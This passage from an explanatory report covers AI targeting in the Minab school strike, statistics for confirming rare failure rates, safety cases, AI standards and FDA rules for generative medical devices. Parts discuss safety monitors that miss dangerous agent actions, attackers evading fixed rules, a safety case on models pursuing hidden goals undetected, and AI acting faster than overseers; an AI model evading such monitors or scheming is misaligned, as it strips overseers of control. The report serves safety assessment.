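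Other evidence also points to hurried review. The same analysis, by a US Air Force officer, quotes the head of US Central Command as saying that AI had compressed processes from hours or days into seconds. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review a target is "exceedingly small". In July a letter on the U.S. Senate's website asked whether the Pentagon had enough targeting staff for operations of this size. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, warned that human decisions could become little more than a "rubber stamp". (Legal duties of human judgement over weapons apply whatever the pace.)

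### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor gives the death toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while some other reports count 123 children. Several news organisations have cited US officials who confirm American involvement. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November 2026, so the account below relies on press reports, many of them based on unnamed officials.

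According to O'Connor's summary, those reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) also blames old satellite images. The most detailed account comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which Erfan (2026) summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration. US databases listed the site as military, but by 2017 walls and separate entrances seem to have cut the school off from the neighbouring base. A 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times, also names the missed note and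 the unconnected systems as the central failures.

Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm, which might have caught the error, had shrunk from ten people to one, though ProPublica reports that the command refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign. According to Erfan's summary, nobody responsible for preventing civilian harm reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

Sources disagree about how much of the blame belongs to AI. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who held people responsible. The later reports do not entirely contradict this, since people had left the wrong entry in the database. It is harder to say whether anyone should have expected Maven to detect the error. Erfan writes that some Central Command staff expected it to flag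 stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are accurate, some of the staff were relying on a check that Palantir did not consider its job.

Anthropic knew even less about what had happened. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company did not know exactly how the military had used its models, or therefore what part Claude had played in the strike. He also said that the use had not broken Anthropic's policies, because "a human makes the final decision", and that he thought this principle had been obeyed. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) calls the two statements difficult to reconcile, which seems fair. Without access to the records, a vendor cannot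 know whether anyone examined this target properly, even if it knows that its customer's procedure requires a human decision.

Even a conscientious officer with the power to refuse might have approved the Minab strike if the file described the target as a military compound. Another ten minutes with the same file would probably not have helped, but a recent satellite image or the analyst's note might have. Approval did not protect anyone there, and going by the published accounts, missing evidence explains that at least as well as lack of time does.

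Central Command has since changed its procedures, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which also relies on Bloomberg. Maven now rechecks the intelligence behind a target, flags inconsistencies and helps analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Staff use more public information and have stricter rules for updating old targets before a strike. Commanders still make the final decision. Maven cannot correct the official databases, so an error there remains until a person fixes it. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", because a military that does not assess its strikes cannot tell whether its tools are making them better or worse.

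## Testing, safety cases and assurance standards

A hospital whose medication assistant has dose checks, a monitor and clinician sign-off must still show that wrong orders are rare enough. Tests can show this for common errors, but rarer errors require more tests. Multiplying the miss rates of several controls requires fewer tests, but the result can be many times too optimistic.

### How many tests a failure rate needs

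Suppose the hospital runs n test cases and none of them fails. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of a clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. A clean run of 3,000 cases therefore supports a claim of less than 1 in 1,000, and a claim of less than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the hospital would then need about 47,000 cases for the same claim.

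A system that only just meets the target will nearly always fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, it has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a failure. At half that rate, the chance is 22%. To pass 95% of the time, it would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 585,000.

Public safety tests are too small to rule out rare harmful answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines eight sets of harmful prompts, the largest of which has 2,100. A model that gives no harmful answers to AdvBench's 520 prompts could still, at 95% confidence, answer harmfully up to 0.57% of the time, or 1 in 174. A model that answers harmfully 1 time in 1,000 has a 73.1% chance of giving no harmful answers to the 313 prompts in StrongREJECT.

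*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) considers when an agent should be allowed to act without approval. An agent that completes ten approved actions in a row without a failure can still have a failure rate of up to 25.9%. The right target also depends on the number of actions. If an agent drafts 2,000 orders a day in a hospital, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about one failure every five days. The hospital should therefore decide how many failures it can accept in a year and use that number to calculate the acceptable rate per order.

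Testing alone is impractical for confirming very low failure rates. Showing that a program fails less than once in a billion runs takes about three billion runs without a failure, according to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026). The paper proposes combining testing with proof. If a proof shows that a program can fail only on a share w of its inputs, the overall failure rate is w times the rate within that share, and only that share needs testing. Suppose a fixed check makes a tenfold overdose impossible for 90% of the hospital's drafts. Showing that the overall rate is below 1 in 10,000 then requires showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 among the other 10%, which takes about 3,000 tests on those drafts without a failure.

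Testers can also make failures more frequent on purpose, count them and extrapolate to the rate in normal use. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes such a method, and one version came within a factor of three of the true rate for 30 of 35 targets. With that error, a true rate of 1 in 10,000 could be estimated as anything from 1 in 3,300 to 1 in 30,000. Such an estimate is good enough for a hospital to decide whether a problem is worth pursuing, but too rough to certify that a target has been met. The failures in the examples were also coding mistakes that a program could recognise, whereas spotting a wrong dose may take a pharmacist.

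### Why a clean result may not apply

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are independent and that they resemble the cases the system will meet. Few test writers have 30,000 separate cases, so they often take a few hundred and vary the wording. Suppose a hospital rewrites each of 300 patient records in 100 ways. If the assistant reads a record correctly in one wording, it will probably do so in most of the others, and the extra versions add little information. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of tests as

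n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of versions of each record and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the results for one record agree. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.5, the 30,000 tests are worth about 594. A clean result would support a claim of less than about 1 in 200.

Including difficult cases in the test matters just as much. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used 200 multiple-choice questions in radiology for which clinicians had marked the dangerous answers. The serious errors clustered in a small subset of the questions. A hospital whose test set left out such questions would judge the model to be much safer than it is. The conditions of use, such as the evidence supplied with each question, also explained more of the variation in safety than the model family did. A vendor's test of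 the same model is therefore weak evidence if the hospital's software supplies different parts of the patient record.

A supervised trial can also mislead. *Scan the Skill* points out that such a trial measures the failure rate under review, while the operator wants to know the rate without review. For instance, staff who know they are in a trial may enter more complete records.

Updates are a further problem, because a result applies only to the model version and instructions tested. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often language models acting as judges let dangerous tool calls through. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 6.8% of 560 such calls in older records, while Sonnet 5, with somewhat different instructions, missed 17.0%. When Yang retested Sonnet 4.6, it missed only 3.8% but wrongly flagged 76 of 379 harmless calls, compared with 6 in the older records. The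 newer instructions left out a list of example threats, which may explain part of the change.

Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for another part of the test, but the service answered 50 of the 112 batches with Opus 4.8. For 36 of those batches, only a version field attached to each answer showed the switch. A hospital whose software does not store that field could spend weeks unknowingly testing a different model from the one it requested.

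### Controls that miss the same errors

Three controls that each miss 10% of errors together miss 0.1% if their misses are independent (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If they all miss the same errors, they together miss 10%, no better than a single control. Measuring each control's miss rate separately does not show which case is closer to the truth.

Even a small shared weakness can make the calculation far too optimistic. Suppose 1% of wrong doses result from a wrong weight in the patient's record, and the dose check, a checking model and the clinician all rely on that weight. At least 1% of wrong doses will then get past all three, ten times the predicted share.

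Yang directly measured how often different controls missed the same actions. The test set contained 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which a control should have blocked. One control was a set of 174 fixed rules that search the text of an action for dangerous patterns. The others were judges, language models that read the action and gave a verdict. The table shows the results for one pair of judges and for the rules paired with one of those judges.

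| Pair | Missed by each alone | Predicted if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

To compare such pairs, Yang calculates how many independent layers a combination is worth:

number of layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For the two judges, this is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3. Depending on the pair and on how Yang counted misses, two judges were worth between about 1.2 and 1.6 layers, and the rules with one judge between 1.8 and 2.1. Judges from different vendors were little better than judges from the same one.

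This favours combining controls that work in different ways, but it does not make the rules sufficient. They covered cloud services poorly, and missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a separate set of cases about those services. Adding a pack of rules for cloud services cut the rules' miss rate by a fifth, but the full combination caught nothing new because the judges had already caught those actions. The tests also included no attempts to evade the controls, and an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Yang found no clear link between the failures of the rules and those of the judges, but could not establish that they fail independently.

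One judge often escalated actions to a person for approval instead of blocking them. It missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if escalations counted as catches, and 9.8% if they did not. The lower figure is right only if the person stops every dangerous action that is escalated, which reviewers who catch 60% of errors will not do.

Filters for harmful requests can also miss the same cases. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that 15 of 21 pairs of monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The hospital should therefore plant errors in the complete system and count how many get past every check.

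### A safety case for the medication assistant

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for aircraft and nuclear plants. A short one for the medication assistant might look like this, with invented figures:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On adult wards, fewer than 1 in 10,000 drafts become an order for ten or more times the right dose. |
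| Argument | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 drafts contain such an overdose, and the fixed dose check misses fewer than 1 in 10 of those. |
| Evidence | In 3,000 randomly chosen cases, the assistant drafted no such overdose. The check stopped all 30 overdoses that testers planted. Logs show that every order passed through the check. |
| Assumptions | The test cases resemble current patients. The planted overdoses resemble the assistant's own. The dose table is correct. |
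| Events that reopen the case | A new model version, system prompt or dose table; use on a children's ward; any tenfold overdose that gets past the check. |

The two rates multiply to 1 in 10,000. Multiplying them is valid even if the model and the check don't fail independently, because the second rate applies only to drafts that contain an overdose. However, the planted errors must be realistic. If testers only add a zero to a correct dose, while the assistant's real overdoses come from wrong patient weights in the record, the check will catch fewer of them than the test suggests. The hospital could reduce this risk by planting overdoses from its own incident reports.

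The argument requires about 3,030 tests instead of 30,000, but each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the hospital can be only 90% confident that both hold. The clinician's signature probably stops some overdoses, but the case leaves it out because the hospital has not measured how many. The case would need separate claims for allergies and for orders in the wrong record.

### Criticisms of safety cases

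People who set out to argue that a system is safe may stop looking for reasons it is not. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

Testing a safety case includes searching for defeaters, the engineers' term for reasons why an argument might fail. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an example case with a table of defeaters. One is that nobody had derived the case's target of 1 in 10,000 or assessed how confident anyone should be in it. Another, rated high, is that the AI might act faster than its overseers could respond. Both are unresolved, but according to the paper, an open defeater is not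 evidence that the case will fail.

People disagree about how many open defeaters a safety case can have. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models could not pursue hidden goals undetected. The company acknowledged that the defeaters it had found were important, but held that the case would stand for the near future. The reviewers replied that nobody can accept the remaining risk while defeaters have no mitigation, and they criticised the lack of a confidence assessment. They also recommend that reviewers look for a case's weak points before reading the developer's assessment. The reviewers' position seems right for a hospital, where the people who bear the risk did not write the case. At the least, someone outside the project should decide whether an open defeater is acceptable.

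Another objection is that safety cases do not suit language models. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), traditional safety cases depend on well-specified boundaries, a stable design and known ways of failing, all of which modern AI lacks. The paper proposes templates that developers can update as a system changes. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins (2026) finds significant limitations in how AI alignment researchers have borrowed from safety engineering, and wants them to draw more fully on its established methods.

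A deployer has an easier task than a vendor because it can choose a narrow claim. The hospital's safety case only has to cover one kind of error on adult wards, not the model's safety in general. The model version is pinned, and engineers can inspect the fixed check. Together, these limits restore most of the boundaries that the method requires.

### What the standards certify

Deployers can use an outside standard instead of inventing their own methods, but most AI standards assess how an organisation works and do not limit how often its products may fail. Sector regulators add their own requirements, such as validation of banks' models and testing of weapons, and the US Food and Drug Administration has made proposals for medical devices.

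IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, uses failure rates. It covers electronic systems that perform a safety function, such as shutting down a machine before it overheats, and sorts these functions into four safety integrity levels. The table gives each level's failure rate limits for functions that act only occasionally, and the number of tests without a failure needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is within the upper limit.

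| Level | Dangerous failures allowed per demand | Clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | about 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

For functions in constant use, the limits are per hour. Even level 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and showing this by testing alone would take about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a failure.

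Manufacturers do not usually reach these levels by testing alone. They calculate the rate of random hardware faults from component data. Software faults come from design, so the standard prescribes specification, coding and review methods that get stricter at each level. These methods suit language models poorly, since nobody can review a model's weights line by line. The 2010 edition advises against using AI even to correct faults at level 2 and above. The practical way to use the standard is to apply it to simple software outside the model, such as a dose limit or a payment cap.

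The IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) also published a technical report on AI inside safety functions, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in 2024. It describes properties, risks and methods to consider but sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. The two bodies have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that is meant to include requirements.

Organisations can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023. An auditor checks that the organisation has policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and a procedure for fixing problems in its AI work. The certificate does not state a failure rate for any product. A vendor could be certified even if its model gets one dose in 50 wrong, provided that the vendor identified and managed that risk as the standard requires.

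The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in January 2023, is voluntary and offers no certification. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Profiles adapt the framework to particular uses. The generative AI profile, published in July 2024, suggests more than 200 actions for addressing risks such as fabricated answers. A hospital can use this list to find gaps in its plans, but it has to set its own risk limits.

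### The European standards

In the European Union, authorities presume that a company that follows a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This presumption of conformity depends on a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first checks whether a standard reflects the AI Act accurately and then submits the reference.

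The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published the first standard for the Act, EN 18286, in July 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it specifies a quality management system for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it concerns the organisation's procedures. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, gives 14 October 2026 as the date it takes effect as a harmonised standard. A vendor relying on the presumption of conformity should confirm the reference in the Official Journal.

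Standards closer to the behaviour of an AI system are not ready. CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to national members for comment in May, as did drafts on logging and cybersecurity. iTeh Standards' catalogue gives publication dates of 30 May 2027 for the logging draft (*prEN 18229-1*) and 12 January 2027 for the cybersecurity draft (*prEN 18282*). Portail Qualité, the Luxembourg government's quality portal, lists 35 standards under development and 18 published.

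CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that the two standards bodies could skip the final vote on a standard if the earlier consultation had a positive outcome. They would then leave comments from that consultation for the next version. The bodies call this exceptional and temporary, but a standard published this way may contain faults that its reviewers have already pointed out.

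### The White House accord

In the United States, six AI companies have promised outside audits. Their executives and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI) on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers: internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee.

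The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company, which September reports called xAI and the White House called SpaceX in December. The accord creates no legal duty, but Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

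The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, give these dates:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
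- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance.

Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies could therefore meet all their own deadlines before an auditor has tested any model. The commitments as reported also include no common test method, acceptable failure rate or penalty for missing a date.

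The controls are also of limited use to a hospital or bank because they focus on cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. An audit of these controls would help a bank worried about its agent's behaviour, but it would not detect wrong doses or misread invoices. Several suppliers of critical work are outside the accord, including Microsoft, whose Copilot the NHS uses; Amazon, which sells access to models through Bedrock; and Alibaba, which made the Qwen model in Yuksel's hospital.

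Under the accord, the auditors report to a committee of the vendor's board. A deployer that wants to use an audit as evidence in its safety case would need a contract that gives it access to the report, and would then have to check that the auditor tested the version the deployer runs.

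## Medical device rules and model updates

A hospital has to reopen its safety case when the model changes, and if the product is a medical device, the change may also need a regulator's permission. The US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has rules designed for devices that stay largely the same once they are on sale, but a product built on a language model can change whenever the vendor updates the model. In August 2026 the FDA asked the public how it should deal with this and related problems, but it has not proposed a binding rule.

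The rules mostly apply to the manufacturer, the company that builds a medical product on the vendor's model, sells it to hospitals and answers to the FDA for it.

### When a language model counts as a device

The FDA generally regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, so the same model can be part of a device in one product and not in another. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists the exceptions that Congress made in 2016, which include software for hospital administration, for keeping patient records, and for storing or displaying certain data. An assistant that only finds documents and drafts appointment letters would probably fall outside the FDA's authority.

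Congress also excluded some clinical decision support, which is software that helps a health professional decide on care. To qualify, the software has to work from medical information about the patient (but not analyse scans or similar signals), make its recommendations to a professional, and let that professional independently review the basis for them. A chatbot that advises patients on treatment does not qualify. The hospital's medication assistant might, if it shows the patient's weight, kidney results and the dosing rule next to each draft so that the clinician can recalculate the dose. It probably would not qualify if it gave only a dose and a confidently worded explanation.

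The FDA relaxed its interpretation of the exclusion in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance treated a single specific recommendation as a sign that software was a device, whereas software that listed options could be exempt. Under the new guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided that the software meets the other conditions. This helps the medication assistant, which drafts one order at a time. But some patients have several appropriate treatments, so the policy could cover the assistant for one patient and not for the next. The FDA can also withdraw the policy without a new law.

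A product outside the definition of a medical device needs no FDA authorisation, either at launch or when its model changes, so manufacturers have a reason to design products that qualify for the exclusion. This can benefit patients if the products show clinicians the evidence and clinicians read it.

There is no official count of authorised devices that use generative models. The FDA's list of AI devices has about 1,450 entries, and in June 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that none appeared to be generative. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported in September that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. However, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) says that the FDA cleared an UpDoc product with a language model in December 2025. Innolitics describes the product as a conversational interface around a fixed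 protocol, which may explain why others do not count it. In March 2026 the FDA gave a patient-facing application from RecovryAI "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but does not permit sale.

### Scoring the risk

The FDA issued the discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on 18 August 2026. The agency says that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy and sets no expectations for future applications. The paper contains 26 questions, and the FDA took comments until 19 October.

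It suggests scoring each function of a product on how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output, and on how independently the function acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes the four levels of independence. The last column applies these levels to medication.

| Level | Example from the FDA | Equivalent for medication |
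|---|---|---|
| Gives information | A score for the risk of future heart disease | Lists a drug's side effects |
| Directs action | A strong recommendation to seek emergency care | Tells a patient to change an insulin dose |
| Acts under a clinician's supervision | Starts a set of clinical orders that a clinician oversees | Drafts an order for signature |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Enters an order without a signature |

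Risk depends on how much harm an error could do as well as on how independently the system acts. Under the same supervision, starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke would rank above prescribing antibiotics for strep throat, because an error is more likely to kill. Advice can also rank high. Innolitics cites the paper's examples of advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain and how to adjust long-acting insulin.

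The FDA would judge how directive a function is by its substance. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), adding "talk to your doctor" might not make an instruction less directive. A conversation may start with general facts and end with an instruction, so testers would have to follow realistic conversations to the end. Sending too many or too few people to hospital would count as an error.

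*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two scales to the usual engineering method of multiplying the probability of harm by its severity. In this reading, more independence means less oversight, so an error is more likely to cause harm. The comparison is reasonable, but it depends on how well supervisors catch errors. If clinicians catch 20% of wrong drafts, as the least experienced radiologists did with wrong suggestions, a supervised function is only slightly safer than an independent one. A manufacturer that wants supervision to count in its favour should have to measure how well it works.

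Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper does not specify which functions are devices, or how the scales relate to the three legal classes of device (low, moderate and high risk). A device's class determines what its manufacturer must do before selling it. Most AI devices so far are in the moderate class and reached the market through a 510(k), an application showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

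### Testing a product like a trainee doctor

Nobody can test a product on every question a user might type, just as no medical exam covers every patient. The FDA is therefore considering an evaluation modelled on how doctors qualify, with an exam followed by supervised practice. The manufacturer would test the finished product, including its prompts and safeguards, because results for the underlying model alone are weak evidence of how the product will perform.

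The exam stage, which the FDA calls benchmarking, has ten possible elements, and the manufacturer would use those that fit the product. The most relevant element for the medication assistant covers doses that depend on weight or kidney function, unit conversions, and implausible values. Others test whether the product recognises emergencies, expresses uncertainty, gives consistent answers when a question is reworded, and stays on task when a user tries to manipulate it. Refusing too many legitimate requests would count as a failure. An agent would also have to detect when a tool returns an error, and stop and check with a person before any irreversible step.

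Clinical confirmation comes next. Innolitics lists five methods in order of rigour:

1. Run the product on real patient data from the past.
2. Run it alongside live care, with its outputs hidden from staff (shadow deployment).
3. Have trained actors play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its handling of real cases.
5. Carry out a prospective study, possibly a randomised trial.

The FDA does not expect every product to need the last of these. Another language model could grade some of the answers if it were independent of the manufacturer and the vendor. Where no single answer is correct, the standard might be a panel's consensus or a median clinician's performance.

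Testing on a sample of topics is less reliable for models than for doctors. Doctors who pass usually avoid absurd mistakes on the untested topics, but a model may calculate 99 hard doses correctly and then misplace a decimal point in an easy one, and its errors recur in every hospital that uses it. The median clinician is also a poor standard for errors such as a tenfold overdose, where the hospital needs a limit on the error rate itself. Lenz makes the more basic criticism that the paper does not discuss how manufacturers should specify what a generative product must do, which they need to know to derive a pass mark.

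### Less evidence before sale, more afterwards

The paper's most important question may be whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That monitoring could include repeating the original tests, having independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watching for drift. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has also asked how to divide this work among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others.

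Innolitics, which sells help with FDA applications, argues strongly for the exchange. It says a study before launch covers one model version and one group of patients and can bankrupt a company before the product earns anything, whereas monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Both points are fair, but monitoring finds a failure only after patients have been exposed to it. The exchange makes more sense for common, mild errors than for rare, deadly ones. Suppose the medication assistant drafts 60,000 orders a month, one in 10,000 contains a dangerous overdose, and clinicians review 500 randomly chosen drafts a month. On average they would see the first overdose after 20 months, by which time the assistant would have drafted about 120.

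Lenz doubts that the FDA would go through with it. The agency's guidance already allows evidence gathered after sale to settle some open questions, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to use this option.

### Files on the underlying models

A manufacturer may know little about the model it has built on. The FDA suggests that model vendors could voluntarily give the agency a confidential "master file" describing the model's structure, the origins of its training data, known failures, results for different patient groups, and commitments to announce updates. With the vendor's permission, a manufacturer could refer to the file in its application without reading it. Submitting the file would not mean that the FDA had approved the model for any medical use, and the manufacturer would still have to show that its own product is safe.

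Such files would save repeated work when many products use one model. But the FDA acknowledges that vendors have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the files useful. A file would describe particular versions of the model, so the vendor would have to revise it at every update. The hospital would not see the file and would still need the manufacturer's test results.

The paper proposes no separate rules for agents. Agents that coordinate appointments or write notes may not be medical devices, but agents that control another device or take clinically significant action could be. The FDA asks whether agents need extra testing when they take long chains of actions, which people have fewer chances to check.

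### Approval for changes in advance

A predetermined change control plan already lets a manufacturer make planned changes to a device without a new application. The plan describes those changes and how the manufacturer will assess them, and the FDA reviews it along with the product. The first plans appeared in 2020, according to Covington, and Congress wrote them into law in 2022.

The FDA's final guidance for AI devices, published in August 2025, recommends that a manufacturer's plan for updates describe each planned modification, set out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release it, and assess its benefits and risks. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that ignores it will probably face more questions. The manufacturer has to submit the plan with the application for the product, so adding a plan later requires another submission.

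A hypothetical plan for the medication assistant might cover switching to the next version of the same vendor's model. The new version would have to draft no tenfold overdose in 3,000 fresh cases and do no worse than the old one for patients with weak kidneys. If it failed either test, the old version would stay in use. It is uncertain whether the FDA would accept a plan for replacing the whole model. Hall Render notes that plans suit changes that a manufacturer can specify in advance, which is hard to do for a model that another company has not finished training. The manufacturer can specify the tests instead, but it will mostly be testing for failures it already knows about.

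### What happens when the vendor updates the model

Suppose a manufacturer sells the medication assistant as an authorised, moderate-risk device that is built on a pinned version of a vendor's model. The vendor announces a new version and says it will switch off the old one in 60 days.

The manufacturer learns of a vendor's change to the model if its contract requires notice or if it follows the vendor's announcements. The hospital usually depends on the manufacturer to tell it. A change control plan can require the manufacturer to notify users or update the product's labelling, but by then the manufacturer has already decided to make the change.

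The manufacturer then retests the complete product. The original test results serve as a baseline, and the tests have to include the prompts, the record search and the dose check. What happens next depends on the results and on the plan:

| Situation | What the manufacturer does |
|---|---|
| The plan covers the change, and the new version passes the plan's tests | Releases the update and keeps records, without a new application |
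| The plan does not cover it, but the change could not significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Documents the reasons in its quality system and releases the update |
| The plan does not cover it, and the change could have a significant effect | Applies to the FDA and waits for clearance |
| The new version fails the tests | Keeps the old version, or withdraws the product |

The manufacturer is the first to judge whether a change could have a significant effect. Replacing the model that writes every draft would seem to qualify, while correcting a typo in a menu would not. Many changes, such as revising a system prompt, fall in between, and the FDA has asked which of these changes manufacturers should be able to handle through their own records.

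The hospital might have to stop using the product while the manufacturer waits for FDA clearance. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting time it spends waiting for the manufacturer. Even if the manufacturer applied on the day of the announcement, the old version would become unavailable a month before the decision was due. A manufacturer without a suitable plan therefore needs a longer notice period in its contract, or a model whose weights it holds.

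The hospital should also test the new version with its own records and drug list before it goes live. A hospital that built the assistant itself has no manufacturer to do the earlier steps.

The vendor may also change something without announcing it. In 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether rerunning a fixed test every night would be enough to catch this, and the FDA has now asked the public a similar question. A nightly test would probably reveal a broad change in behaviour, but not a small rise in rare overdoses.

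### The responses

The FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the products. This argument is strong for tests of the product, which a small clinic could hardly repeat, but weaker for local conditions, since only the hospital knows how many drafts each pharmacist has to review. The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation, called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation.

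The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers, vendors and hospital systems, supports the two scales but argues that a score should influence how much evidence a manufacturer provides, not decide the device's legal class or route to market. It also asks for objective criteria with worked examples, because two manufacturers could now score the same product differently. The Chamber warns that if a small difference in score brought much heavier requirements, companies would design products around the boundary instead of the risk.

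The Chamber also opposes treating every product for patients as riskier. A tool that prepares questions for the next appointment is less dangerous than one that recommends changing a dose tonight, whoever reads the output. The Chamber also wants tests of particular tasks instead of a general claim of "competency", which might suggest that a product has a doctor's full range of skills. Such tests would also benefit patients, since a product could score well on average across ten skills and still be weak at calculating doses.

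Device makers and patients had already disagreed about how to monitor AI devices in use, in a consultation that closed in December 2025. Healthcare Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting after sale, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do that reporting, and device companies wanted the FDA to rely on its existing rules. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that AdvaMed, the device makers' main lobby group, had also argued that existing powers were enough for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology said the FDA needed to update its procedures.

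### Does the FDA have the power?

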